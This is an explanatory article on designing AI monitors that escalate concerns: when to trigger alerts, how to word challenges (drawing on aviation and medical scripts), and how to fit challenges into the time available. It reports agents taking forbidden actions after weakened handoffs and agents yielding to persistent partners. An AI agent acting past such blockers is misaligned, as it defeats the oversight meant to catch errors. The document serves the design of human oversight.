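Qwen improved only with both changes. Thinking alone made its predictions more accurate but also made the model escalate less, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. GPT-5-mini improved with either change alone, possibly because its lowest setting still allows some reasoning. The thinking conditions used only 50 scenarios each, so differences of a few points mean little.

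Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on answers that take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model made almost every decision correctly, including those about films, a subject not covered in its training.

This success depended on the prompt supplying the accuracy. Without that figure, the model made one up, usually between 75 and 85 percent, and its score fell to about 84 percent. At a cost ratio of four, where the exact figure matters most, the score fell to between 48 and 68 percent. Training had taught the model the arithmetic but not how to judge its own accuracy. A monitor watching another agent's commands will rarely receive a reliable probability with each one, so someone still has to calibrate the monitor's confidence on cases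 with known outcomes.

### Escalating partway through an answer

An agent can decide that it needs help before it finishes its work. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats this decision as an optimal-stopping problem, which involves choosing when to stop gathering information and act. A junior model writes an answer step by step and keeps updating its estimated chance of success. At each step it either continues or hands the task to a stronger model.

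The simplest rule compares handing over now with finishing the answer alone. If each further step costs k and there are n steps left, the junior should escalate when its estimated chance of success falls below

q − R/W + nk/W

Here q is the senior model's chance of being right, R is the cost of escalating, and W is the cost of a wrong answer. The last term makes the threshold highest at the start, when the junior has the most work left.

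This rule tends to escalate too early because it ignores what the junior might learn by continuing. An agent that is unsure after one sentence may be much surer after five. The optimal policy accounts for this by working backwards from the last step, where it chooses whichever of answering or escalating has the lower expected loss. At each earlier step, it compares the loss from escalating now with the loss from taking one more step plus the expected loss from choosing well afterwards.

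Shaikh simulated 40-step answers with a junior agent that succeeded 60 percent of the time and a senior agent that succeeded 90 percent. The simple rule started with a threshold of 0.83 and escalated 62 percent of tasks after a single step. The optimal policy kept its threshold below 0.1 until the final step, when it rose to 0.75. In total, the optimal policy escalated 40 percent of tasks and reached 96.0 percent accuracy, while the simple rule escalated 68 percent and reached 93.4 percent. Waiting is not always better, because the best policy can be to escalate at once when steps use a lot of resources.

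Neither policy can correct a junior that is confidently wrong. Shaikh added tasks on which the junior was failing but produced the same signals as when it was succeeding. As these rose from none to 30 percent of the failing cases, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 percent and the escalation rate from 47 to 37 percent. Shaikh concludes that work on calibration will usually achieve more than work on a cleverer stopping rule.

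A small test with real models used 257 programming problems. The junior was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model, and the senior was a 7-billion-parameter version. Alone, the junior solved 62.3 percent of the problems and the senior 80.9 percent. A model writes text one piece, or token, at a time. Shaikh estimated the junior's chance of success from how evenly it spread probability over possible next tokens and how strongly it favored the one it chose.

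The test confirmed two of three predictions that Shaikh had published beforehand. First, the estimate improved as the junior wrote. Given one attempt that succeeded and one that failed, it rated the successful one higher 51 percent of the time at the start, little better than guessing, and 76 percent by the end. Second, a system that escalated midway reached about 75 percent accuracy with 30 percent fewer generated tokens than one that let the junior finish first. The midway system escalated 37 percent of the problems, on average 29 percent of the way through. Shaikh did not test the third prediction, that this advantage shrinks as calibration gets worse.

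The total number of tokens was about the same as when the junior worked alone, but this overstates the saving because tokens from a larger model cost more to produce. The test also used one fixed threshold, so it provides little evidence about the optimal policy, whose threshold changes with time. The senior failed 43 of the 97 problems that the junior failed, so no trigger would have produced correct answers to those 43.

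### The burden of false alarms

A threshold that is sensible for one action can be unworkable for a whole day's actions. Suppose a group of agents takes 10,000 actions a day and 0.1 percent of them, or 10, are dangerous. A monitor detects 95 percent of the dangerous actions and raises a false alarm on 2 percent of the safe ones:

- True alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.02 = 199.8, or about 200

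The reviewer receives about 209 alarms, and roughly one in 22 is real. Checking them all at three minutes each takes more than ten hours.

With the costs used earlier, this monitor is not worth having. Reviewing 209 alarms at 5 each costs about 1,046 and prevents 9.5 errors that would have cost 950. If a wrong action cost 1,000 instead of 100, the same reviews would prevent 9,500 in damage, far more than they cost. Better detection would barely change the workload, since even a perfect detector would catch only 0.5 more dangerous actions per day. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2 percent to 0.2 percent would leave about 20 false alarms, and nearly one alarm in three would be real.

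Security teams have had this problem for decades. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) traces it to the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare real attacks are. The survey cites one large operation in which only about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack.

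The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer checks the two-hundredth alarm as carefully as the first. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated approval requests make reviewers less careful, until they respond by reflex. Each extra alarm can then reduce the chance that the reviewer catches a real one.

In Turan's model of this effect, a reviewer makes no mistakes until they reach their capacity, a certain number of reviews. Each further review makes them two percentage points less reliable, down to a minimum of 20 percent. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the safest policy sent 64 percent of actions to the reviewer and let 42 percent of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57 percent when every action was sent. If a reviewer with a capacity of 50 faced the 209 alarms above, with the real ones spread evenly through the day, they would catch fewer than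 half of the 9.5 real ones.

The general result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Two-thirds of Turan's test actions needed approval or blocking, a far higher share than in ordinary work, so the 64 percent figure is not a target for other systems.

The missing evidence is a measured curve of how people's responses change as false alarms increase. Turan proposes a study of human reviewers and believes it would produce the first such curve for the review of agents' actions. The cockpit observations offer a partial substitute. Airlines required a callout 1,000 feet before every assigned altitude, and pilots omitted it or made it late 137 times in 60 flights. The researchers thought some of these pilots had sensibly put more urgent work first. This suggests that people drop routine warnings when they are busy, which may be when they need them most, although a callout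 is not a false alarm.

A system could also adjust its threshold to the reviewer's workload. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes using operators' software to estimate their workload, then directing their attention where it matters most. Under the cost rule, R rises as a reviewer tires, so the threshold falls and only more doubtful actions reach them. This protects the reviewer's attention, but the actions that no longer reach them are just as dangerous as before. During busy periods, the system might need to hold some of those actions until a rested reviewer is free.

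### Graded alerts

A monitor can reduce the burden by giving alarms different levels of urgency. The FAA advises using warnings sparingly in written procedures because overuse makes them less effective. It also notes that "warning" often signals more urgency than "caution". An AI monitor could likewise interrupt a person for the most serious cases, put doubtful ones in a queue and log the rest.

Suppose the monitor in the example can rank its 209 alarms, and the top 20 contain 7 of the 9.5 real ones. Reviewing those 20 costs 100 and prevents 700 in damage. Reviewing the other 189 would cost 945 and prevent only 250, so they should go to a cheaper review, such as a second automated check at 0.5 each. The same cost rule applies at every level, using that level's review cost.

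Grading only helps if the scores separate dangerous actions from safe ones. Turan's automated guard could not do this on its test set, which deliberately included disguised attacks and harmless commands that looked alarming. To catch every dangerous action, it had to flag nearly all the safe ones too. A developer in this position may do better with a measured trigger that ignores the score, such as one that sends every irreversible deletion of recent data for review.

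The receiver also has to be able to tell alerts apart. In 2005 a Helios Airways Boeing 737 climbed out of Cyprus with its pressurisation system set to manual, and the cabin did not pressurise properly. A warning horn sounded, but on that aircraft the same horn signalled both low cabin pressure and incorrect take-off configuration. The pilots apparently took it for the take-off warning and kept climbing until they lost consciousness, and all 121 people on board died.

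## The script: what is said and in what order

Even when a trigger prompts a monitor to speak, its message can give the decision-maker nothing to act on. Aviation and medicine therefore teach scripts whose wording becomes stronger if the first attempt fails.

### A correct observation, hedged

On 13 January 1982, Air Florida Flight 90 took off from Washington National Airport after a long wait in heavy snow, stalled and hit a bridge over the Potomac, killing 78 people. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, ice had apparently plugged the probes that supply the engine thrust gauges. The gauges showed full take-off thrust while the engines were producing much less.

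The first officer was flying. Early in the take-off roll, he said something "don't seem right", then said outright that it was not right. The captain answered, "Yes it is, there's eighty", apparently meaning their speed in knots. The first officer disagreed again, then said "maybe it is" and finally "I don't know". In AVweb's *CVR Transcript for the Crash of Air Florida Flight 90*, 33 seconds pass between his first remark and the captain's call of V1, the speed beyond which a crew is normally committed to taking off.

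The first officer was right, but he never named what looked wrong or asked for anything. Even with the recording, investigators could only suggest that he meant the slow acceleration, the quiet engines or the position of the thrust levers. He could have said "We're accelerating too slowly, reject the take-off" in a few seconds. The NTSB's probable cause included the captain's failure to reject the take-off after hearing about the abnormal readings.

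Ute Fischer of the Georgia Institute of Technology and Judith Orasanu of NASA suggest in Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Communication* that the warning failed partly because it was indirect. A listener can take an indirect remark at face value and miss the request behind it, or mistake politeness for indecision. They cite research by Linde, who found that captains acted on first officers' suggestions less often when the suggestions were indirect.

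The first officer may have hedged partly because he was unsure. The thrust gauges looked normal, and while taxiing he had predicted that the wings would shed most of their ice during take-off. He did more than hint, though. Before the take-off roll he proposed fairly plainly that they check the wings again. The captain replied that they would be leaving in a minute, and the proposal failed because the first officer did not follow it up.

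### From hint to command

To find out how pilots word corrections, Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, gave 157 pilots from three US airlines eight short descriptions of incidents. In each, the other pilot was flying and had made a mistake. The participants wrote down exactly what they would say. In one incident, the aircraft is heading for a storm 25 miles away, and the researchers illustrate six kinds of request with it, from most to least direct:

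| Kind of request | Example |
|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." |
| Crew obligation | "I think we need to deviate right about now." |
| Crew suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." |
| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." |
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." |

Captains mostly gave commands, and first officers mostly gave hints. Both became more direct as the risk rose. Commands went from 47 to 63 percent of captains' requests, and first officers used four times as many statements of crew obligation. Fischer, in *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, reports that the three most direct kinds of request together rose from 24 to 47 percent of first officers' requests, though hints were still their most common choice. But first officers hinted more when the risk was high and the captain's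 mistake was also embarrassing.

The pattern held for men and women. Among 376 pilots from three European countries, the gap between ranks was smaller, and first officers in one group switched mainly to commands when the risk was high. So training or custom can probably change the habit of hinting to superiors.

Fischer and Orasanu then asked 63 US pilots to imagine that they had made the mistakes themselves and to rate how well each wording would get them to act. Captains and first officers both rated statements of crew obligation above commands, even at high risk. They also gave higher ratings to requests that came with a reason, and did not find these less direct. The best-rated challenge to a captain would therefore be something like "We've got cells on the radar, I think we need to turn left", which states the problem and presents the turn as the crew's shared duty.

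Captains also rated hints fairly highly, which seems to contradict Linde. This may be partly because many of the hints pilots wrote, such as "Clearance was to 9000!", leave only one possible response. The rating scale also reserved its top score for wording "highly appropriate to the problem while maintaining a positive crew climate", so a command that worked but annoyed the captain would have lost points. Finally, the ratings are opinions about written sentences from people who knew that a mistake had occurred. A captain who believes that all is well may pay less attention to a hint.

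The largest gap for escalation is that the studies cover only the first attempt. Fischer says she does not know what first officers would do if the captain failed to respond, and suggests that training should give them follow-up strategies.

### The two-challenge rule

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) teaches medical teams one such follow-up, which human-factors experts first developed for airline crews. Under AHRQ's *Tool: Two-Challenge Rule*, a team member who gets no response to a first assertion must voice the concern assertively at least twice, to make sure the other person has heard it. If the outcome is still unacceptable, the team member must take stronger action, normally by going to a supervisor and on up the chain of command while telling the whole team.

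The rule also requires the person being challenged to acknowledge the concern. Even if they do, the challenger escalates when the outcome is unacceptable. For example, a surgeon who says "noted" and carries on has met the duty to acknowledge, but the challenger should still call the supervisor.

In AHRQ's invented example, an aide in a care home tells a kitchen worker that a resident needs a soft meal. He answers that the menu card is marked "regular diet". She repeats her concern and explains that the resident has just come from the dentist and that the nurse ordered soft food, and he takes the tray back to ask his supervisor. The rule only requires her to repeat the concern, but her second challenge is better than her first because it includes evidence that the menu card was out of date.

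AHRQ's wording leaves it unclear whether the first assertion counts as one of the two challenges. "At least" also sets no maximum, so a timid challenger could keep repeating the concern and never reach the stronger step. People can settle this between themselves, but a developer writing the rule into software has to choose a number. The rule gives no waiting time between challenges. It also lets the challenger decide what counts as an acceptable outcome, so a monitor that has reasoned its way into agreeing with its superior will accept the outcome and stop.

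### PACE and CUS

PACE, another aviation script, stands for probe, alert, challenge and emergency. Each step has a different purpose, and the speaker moves to the next one if the answer leaves the problem unresolved. At Washington in 1982, the first officer might have probed by asking what thrust the captain was seeing, then alerted him that the aircraft was accelerating too slowly. He would next have challenged the decision to continue by saying that they should reject the take-off, and in the emergency step told the captain to reject it now.

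Starting with a question suits a monitor that may be missing something, since the captain may have a good explanation. But the captain may not hear the concern behind the question, as happened when the first officer asked whether she should go around. The four words don't specify whether a speaker may skip steps when time is short. Four attempts in 33 seconds would have left about eight seconds for each, including the reply. The words also don't specify whether "emergency" means a last warning or permission to take the controls.

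A medical script called ARCC has a more clearly defined final step. Its steps are asking a question, requesting a change, stating a concern and using the chain of command (Society of Hospital Medicine, 2025). Taken literally, this order puts the request before the concern that justifies it. The pilots' ratings suggest that giving the two together would be better.

In CUS, the speaker says "I am concerned", then "I am uncomfortable", then "this is a safety issue". AHRQ's *Tool: CUS* compares these signal words to "caution" and "danger" signs, which catch the eye because everyone knows what they mean. If the other person does not acknowledge the safety issue, someone should notify a supervisor.

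Versions of the script differ on when the speaker should move to the next statement. In AHRQ's version, the speaker gives the concern and the reason for discomfort one after the other, then calls the matter a safety issue only if the conflict is not resolved. In the American Hospital Association's *CUS*, the speaker says "uncomfortable" only if "concerned" does not work, and the last step is a demand to stop the work. Colleagues who learned different versions could disagree about whether "uncomfortable" is a second warning or part of the first.

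CUS also leaves the content to the speaker. In a practice script from the Minnesota Hospital Association, a surgeon tells an anaesthetist that he is concerned about a patient's blood pressure. The anaesthetist says it is fine. As the pressure keeps falling, the surgeon says he is really uncomfortable, he is going to stop and they need another pair of hands. After a second dismissal, he calls it a safety issue and asks for anaesthesia back-up. His requests become more specific at each step, which is good practice. But he never gives a blood pressure reading, so the anaesthetist has to weigh his own confidence against the surgeon's unease.

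### What an AI monitor's challenge should contain

Signal words may matter to AI agents as well. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied handoffs, the summaries and plans that one agent passes to the next. In each test, a reviewing agent had correctly found a blocker, an unmet condition that forbids an action until someone meets it. In one example, the reviewer reports that a document needs security approval before anyone sends it. The handoff describes the approval as a formality, and the next agent mentions that the approval is missing but sends the document anyway.

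The researchers ran 64 weakened handoffs through two setups of the acting agent, which chose a forbidden action 85.2 percent of the time. They then restored four fields: a label saying that the problem blocks the action, the unmet condition, the person who can resolve it and a permitted alternative. Forbidden actions fell to zero. When they left out only the label, the agent chose a forbidden action in 7 percent of runs and recognised the blocker in 40.6 percent. Leaving out any one of the other fields produced no forbidden actions, and recognition stayed above 90 percent.

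In a related comparison, adding only the label cut forbidden actions from 81.2 percent to zero, while adding only the unmet condition cut them to 73.4 percent. As at Washington, mentioning the problem did little without a clear statement of what the problem required.

The label's advantage comes partly from the study's design. The researchers had told the acting agent to treat an explicit blocker as binding and a caveat as optional, and some of their repairs also updated the recommended action. The tasks were also synthetic. The result mainly shows that an agent can follow a label when it has been told what the label means, which is also how the words in CUS should work. It leaves open whether an orchestrator would obey the word "stop" from a monitor it had not been told to heed.

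For a challenge to a decision that is about to take effect, a usable message needs these fields, along with a label for its strength:

- the action objected to, identified exactly enough that the receiver can hold it and nothing else
- the evidence, with its source, so that the receiver can check it
- the predicted harm, including whether anyone could undo it
- the time left before the action takes effect
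- a safer alternative that the receiver could choose at once
- what the monitor will do if no reply comes

Several recent designs specify what an agent should send when it needs a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) proposes a handoff package with a statement of the task, a summary of progress, the reason for escalating with its evidence, the context needed to resume, and suggested next steps. This package works well for deferral. A challenge goes to someone who already has the task and is about to act, so it can give less background but must include the deadline. The guide also describes a message from a safety-checking agent that contains the original recommendation, the concern, a confidence score and a more conservative alternative. This message is closer to a challenge but, like the handoff package, it omits how much time is left and what will happen if no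 one replies.

The Consultation Request Pack in *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) is also built for deferral. A coding agent sends one when it cannot resolve a doubt, its work keeps failing validation, it has used up its budget, or a rule requires consultation. These triggers all concern the agent's own work, not mistakes by the agent or person above it.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) does deal with unanswered messages. In one example, a customer with two open orders mentions cancelling only one, and the support agent sends a person a question with set answers and a default that applies if nobody replies in time. In a challenge, the default can decide the outcome. A decision-maker can win by ignoring the message if the default is to proceed, and one busy supervisor can stop work if the default is to hold. The better default is usually the one that is easier to undo.

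### One incident at three strengths

Suppose a company uses AI agents to pay its suppliers. A batch of 212 payments goes to the bank at 15:00, and one of them sends $48,000 to a firm called Harlow Packaging. A monitor notices that Harlow's bank details changed yesterday after an email and that nobody has a record of phoning to check. The company lets the monitor hold a single payment as its last step. If a human supervisor is in charge of the batch, the monitor's first message at 14:30 might read:

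"I'm concerned about the $48,000 payment to Harlow Packaging. Its bank details changed yesterday after an email, and I can't find a record of anyone phoning to confirm them. If the new account is false, we probably won't recover the money. I think we should hold this payment and send the other payments at 15:00. I'll check back with you at 14:40."

The supervisor replies that Harlow has been a supplier for years. That is true, but it does not address the new account. At 14:40 the monitor writes:

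"I'm not comfortable with this payment going out. We do know Harlow, but nobody has confirmed the new account. We need to phone the number on last year's contract before we pay. Please tell me by 14:50 whether you'll hold it. If I don't hear from you, I'll hold this one payment and call the finance director."

No answer comes. Meanwhile the monitor compares the email with older ones and finds that the sender's address differs from Harlow's by one letter. At 14:50 it writes:

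"Stop the Harlow payment. The request to change the account came from an address that isn't Harlow's. I've put the payment on hold and called the finance director, who will decide whether to release it. The other 211 payments can go at 15:00."

If an orchestrator is running the batch, the monitor can send the same challenges as structured messages:

| Field | 14:30 | 14:40 | 14:50 |
|---|---|---|---|
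| Label | Concern | Challenge | Stop |
| Action | Pay Harlow $48,000 | Same | Same |
| Evidence | Account changed by email; no phone check on record | No new evidence; reply did not address the account | Sender's address differs from Harlow's by one letter |
| Chance the account is false | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| Predicted harm | $48,000, probably unrecoverable | Same | Same |
| Time left | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
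| Safer alternative | Hold this payment, send the rest | Same, and phone the number on the contract | Send the rest |
| Without a reply | Repeat at 14:40 | Hold the payment at 14:50 and call the finance director | Payment stays on hold until the director decides |

The messages to the supervisor use "we" and give reasons because pilots rated that kind of wording highly. The same wording may not help with an orchestrator. The greater danger there is that an agent in between summarises the message and turns "stop" into "some concerns about Harlow", so the message's fields should reach the orchestrator unchanged.

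### Stronger evidence or a missing reply

Between 14:30 and 14:40, the monitor's wording became firmer, although its evidence did not change. This was justified because time was running out and the supervisor's answer had missed the point. The estimated chance of fraud stayed at 30 percent, because a weak reply is hardly evidence of fraud. It rose to 90 percent only when the monitor found the false address.

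In the surgical script, these two reasons for stronger words occur at the same time, since the patient's blood pressure falls while the anaesthetist dismisses the concern. An AI monitor can report them in separate fields, raising the label after each failed attempt and changing the probability only when the evidence changes. If it instead calls something a safety issue merely because it has asked three times, the receiver can't tell whether the danger is grave or the earlier messages just weren't read.

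A monitor does not need to exaggerate its confidence to justify a firm request. If the phone call costs $20, the cost rule from the previous section justifies making the call whenever the chance of losing the $48,000 is above about 0.04 percent, and the monitor estimates that chance at 30 percent.

The monitor should also be able to lower its estimate. If the supervisor had answered that she phoned Harlow that morning and forgot to record it, the monitor should have checked with her and withdrawn the challenge. The first officer of Air Florida 90 weakened his objection after hearing an airspeed, which was weak evidence about the engines. A useful rule is for a monitor to lower its estimate only when a reply addresses the evidence, not when the other party just repeats the decision.

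Strong wording would stop working if it were used constantly. AHRQ advises teams to keep the two-challenge rule for cases where someone may be at high risk of harm, but gives no figures on the effects of overuse. The pilots in Fischer and Orasanu's study also thought direct wording was less effective when the risk was low. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey, finds no settled protocol for agents escalating to people and warns that asking a person to confirm every action can remove the benefit of delegating the work.

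AI receivers might also yield too readily to urgent wording. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, agents tended to give way to a more persistent partner. An orchestrator that did the same would drop sound decisions whenever a mistaken monitor insisted, and its log would record these reversals as successful challenges. Developers should therefore check how often the strongest label is justified, including in cases where the orchestrator complied.

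## The clock: fitting challenges into the time available

A monitor with good evidence and clear wording can still run out of time. The two-challenge rule sets no waiting time between challenges, so anyone who adopts it has to work out how many challenges will fit before the action takes effect, and what should happen if nobody answers.

### The time budget

Let T be the time left when a problem first appears, d the time the monitor takes to detect it, r the length of one round of speaking and waiting for a reply, and a the time the protective action takes. Then n challenges fit if

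d + nr + a ≤ T

Suppose 30 seconds are left, detection takes 5 seconds, each challenge round takes 8 and the protective action takes 6. That leaves 30 − 5 − 6 = 19 seconds for talking, which is enough for two rounds. The monitor makes its first challenge at 5 seconds, repeats it at 13 and starts the protective action at 21. The action finishes at 27 seconds, with 3 seconds to spare.

With only 15 seconds left, the same subtraction leaves 4 seconds, or half a round, so no challenge fits. The monitor must start with a command, such as "go around", or take the protective action itself if it has the authority. After a command, it has 4 seconds to see whether the receiver obeys. A question would use up that time even if it got a sensible answer.

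A small delay can leave time for one fewer challenge. In the 30-second case, a monitor that takes 9 seconds to detect the problem instead of 5 has time for only one challenge. If the protective action usually takes 6 seconds but sometimes takes 10, the whole process with two challenges would sometimes take 31 seconds, so it is safer to plan with the slower times than with averages.

### Collision warnings on airliners

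The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns airline crews about nearby aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. It has to work for aircraft that approach each other at up to 1,200 knots, so it measures danger mainly in seconds instead of miles. According to the FAA's TCAS guide, hosted on SKYbrary, the system queries the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second and divides the distance to each by the closing speed. Two aircraft 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 800 knots have 45 seconds left.

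If the aircraft are also close in altitude, or soon will be, TCAS first gives a traffic advisory. A voice announces "Traffic, traffic", and a display shows the crew where to look. If the aircraft keep converging, a resolution advisory follows some 10 to 15 seconds later with an instruction such as "Climb, climb". The thresholds depend on altitude:

| Altitude in feet | Time left at traffic advisory | Time left at resolution advisory |
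|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 above ground | 20 s | None given |
| 1,000 to 2,350 above ground | 25 s | 15 s |
| 2,350 to 5,000 | 30 s | 20 s |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 40 s | 25 s |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 45 s | 30 s |
| Above 20,000 | 48 s | 35 s |

Longer thresholds would give pilots more time but also produce more unnecessary alerts, so TCAS compromises by alerting in two stages. An unnecessary early alert does little harm because it only prompts the crew to look. The later alert starts with a command because there is no time left for discussion.

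The designers of TCAS assume that the pilot will start the manoeuvre within 5 seconds and reach a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute. Suppose a crew at 8,000 feet gets a "Climb" instruction with 25 seconds left, while the other aircraft stays level at the same height. By a rough calculation, a crew that reacts in 5 seconds will climb about 460 feet before the aircraft meet, which is more than the 350 feet of separation that TCAS aims for at that altitude. A crew that takes 10 seconds will climb only about 340 feet. The assumption also fails if the crew obeys someone else, as one crew did before the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany.

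If the first instruction is not enough, TCAS can strengthen it, for example from "Climb" to "Increase climb". The designers assume that pilots respond to these later instructions within 2.5 seconds and reach a rate of 2,500 feet per minute. Pilots therefore have less time to respond than they had for the first instruction and must change altitude faster, presumably because they are already alert and flying the manoeuvre.

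A short deadline also leaves no time to clear up a misunderstanding. An earlier version of TCAS announced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to tell pilots to climb or descend more slowly. Some pilots did the opposite and flew closer to the other aircraft. The current version announces "Level off, level off", which can call for a bigger change than necessary but is hard to misunderstand.

A clock based only on time left can miss a danger that approaches slowly. Two aircraft half a mile apart and closing at 20 knots have 90 seconds left, well above every threshold in the table, yet a small turn could bring them together almost at once. TCAS therefore also uses fixed distances. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, it can issue a resolution advisory for any aircraft within 0.55 nautical miles that is also too close in altitude. A monitor of software agents could use a second trigger, such as the amount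 of money or data at stake, in case its estimate of the time left is wrong.

### When a driver does not take over

If the crew ignores TCAS, the aircraft stays on its path, because the pilots are flying it. The rules for automated lane keeping in cars cover what happens when the human does not respond at all. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without driver input. They may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, which a later amendment, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), raised to 130 km/h. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation.

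When the system meets a situation it cannot handle, it issues a transition demand, which is a request for the driver to take over. The demand begins with a visual signal and either a sound or a warning the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat. The system must escalate the demand within 4 seconds and keep it at the stronger level until it ends. If the car is moving, the escalated demand must include a warning the driver can feel. The system keeps driving throughout.

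If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre at least 10 seconds after the demand began. It turns on the hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². In time-budget terms, the sequence is a first round of up to 4 seconds, a second round that fills the rest of the 10 seconds, and then the protective action.

The transition demand is a deferral rather than a challenge, but the same arithmetic applies. When the system knows about an event in advance, such as the motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 361 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s². The demand must therefore come at least about 520 metres before the exit, unless the car slows while it waits. At 60 km/h,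 about 200 metres is enough.

The car waits less time for the driver when the danger is closer. After a severe failure of the car or the lane-keeping system, it may begin the minimum-risk manoeuvre at once. If a collision is so close that only braking at 5 m/s² or more could prevent it, the car must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver. This is the 15-second case from the time budget, in which the procedure must start with an action.

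The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available before it needs an answer. The system must have at least two signs of availability from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate movement. Without them, it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. Taking hold of the wheel is not always enough to end a demand, as the system must also confirm that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road. An AI monitor could likewise check whether a supervisor is online before it starts the clock, and send the challenge to someone else if not.

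Ten seconds is a legal minimum, and a distracted driver may not be able to take over well in that time. Stopping isn't always safe either, since a stationary car on a motorway is a hazard. The regulation requires the car to stop wherever the risk is lowest, which may be the hard shoulder, or its own lane if the shoulder isn't an option.

A fully driverless car has no driver to wait for, so it must carry out the whole procedure itself. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum has approved the first global regulations for such vehicles. An official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects them to take effect in January 2027.

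### What time pressure does to the receiver

A person who answers in time may still answer badly. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) had people choose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time, and otherwise a weaker medicine or a wrong one. Some participants saw the recommendation with the question. Others answered first, then saw it and could change their answer. Participants under time pressure saw a countdown from 60 seconds for each alien, but could continue after it reached zero.

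The researchers measured overreliance, meaning how often people gave the same answer as the AI when the AI's answer was wrong or second best. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between shifts with and without a timer. When the advice came with the question, overreliance was 51 percent without the timer and 56 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who had worked with a timer also kept hurrying after it was gone, which made the two conditions harder to compare.

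In the second experiment, 316 people worked either with or without a timer for the whole 20 minutes. This time, the timer clearly increased overreliance on advice shown with the question. Under time pressure, people who answered before seeing the advice relied less on bad advice but took longer. In the first experiment, answering first took 56 seconds per case under time pressure, compared with 39 seconds when the advice came with the question.

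Answering before seeing the AI's advice doesn't remove the problem. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, a task on which people do little better than chance. All of them answered before seeing the AI's advice, which was wrong half the time. In one condition, participants earned a bonus only if they gave the right answer within 30 seconds.

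People took about 20 seconds per review with the time limit and 30 seconds without it, so they hurried more than they had to. Their accuracy fell slightly. The harm was clearest when the advice came with an explanation written by ChatGPT. Under time pressure, these participants were worse at adopting correct advice and at keeping their own correct answers when the advice was wrong.

Hurrying a supervisor may therefore make them worse at telling good challenges from bad ones, which is different from making them obey or ignore the monitor. It may also make them quicker to approve an agent's mistaken plan when no monitor has objected. These effects were modest, and the participants were members of the public who did unfamiliar tasks for small bonuses. Trained supervisors might cope better, or they might hurry more when the stakes are real.

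A monitor with an hour available could ask the supervisor for their own view of the action before showing its objection. This took 17 extra seconds in the alien experiment, which would be more than half of a 30-second limit but would hardly matter in an hour.

### Agents that act faster than people answer

Giving people longer to think is risky if the action can go ahead before they decide. A supervisor may spend ten minutes considering a deletion that takes two seconds, and the data will be gone by the time they reach a decision.

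Software agents' actions usually take effect before a supervisor can answer a challenge. If an action takes effect in two seconds and the supervisor needs 20 minutes, there is no time for even one challenge, however well the monitor words it. The developer has to increase the time left, T, by changing how the action runs.

The most direct way to make time for challenges is to hold the action. Agent software can suspend a task until someone answers, and a one-hour hold allows two 20-minute rounds and leaves almost 20 minutes for the protective action. The monitor can send the second challenge to a different person in case the first is away. But a held action can go out of date. An order to buy shares may make sense at 10:00 and be a mistake at 10:40, so the agent should check the conditions again before it proceeds.

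Some actions can run slowly instead. Suppose an agent is about to email 100,000 customers about a price rise, and a monitor suspects that the new price is wrong. At full speed, all the emails might go out within a minute, but at 100 a minute, only 2,000 will have gone out when the supervisor answers 20 minutes later. Slowing down limits the harm without stopping the work, but it doesn't suit an action whose first step does most of the damage, such as publishing a password.

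A developer can also make the action reversible. If a "delete" command moves files to a store that keeps them for seven days, T becomes seven days instead of two seconds. The agent can continue, and the supervisor can review its deletions later. This works only if someone reviews them and the agent cannot empty the store. It also does little for actions that affect people outside the system, since a follow-up email to customers cannot undo the first one.

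The three methods have different drawbacks, so a developer might hold payments to new accounts, slow down mass emails and make deletions reversible. Holding every action would be simpler but would soon overload the supervisor.

### The default on timeout

Every hold needs a default on timeout, which is what happens to the pending action if nobody answers by the deadline. The cost rule for triggers can be adapted to choose it. Let p be the probability that the action is right, W the harm if a wrong action goes ahead, and D the harm from stopping a right one. Stopping is the safer default when

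(1 − p)W > pD

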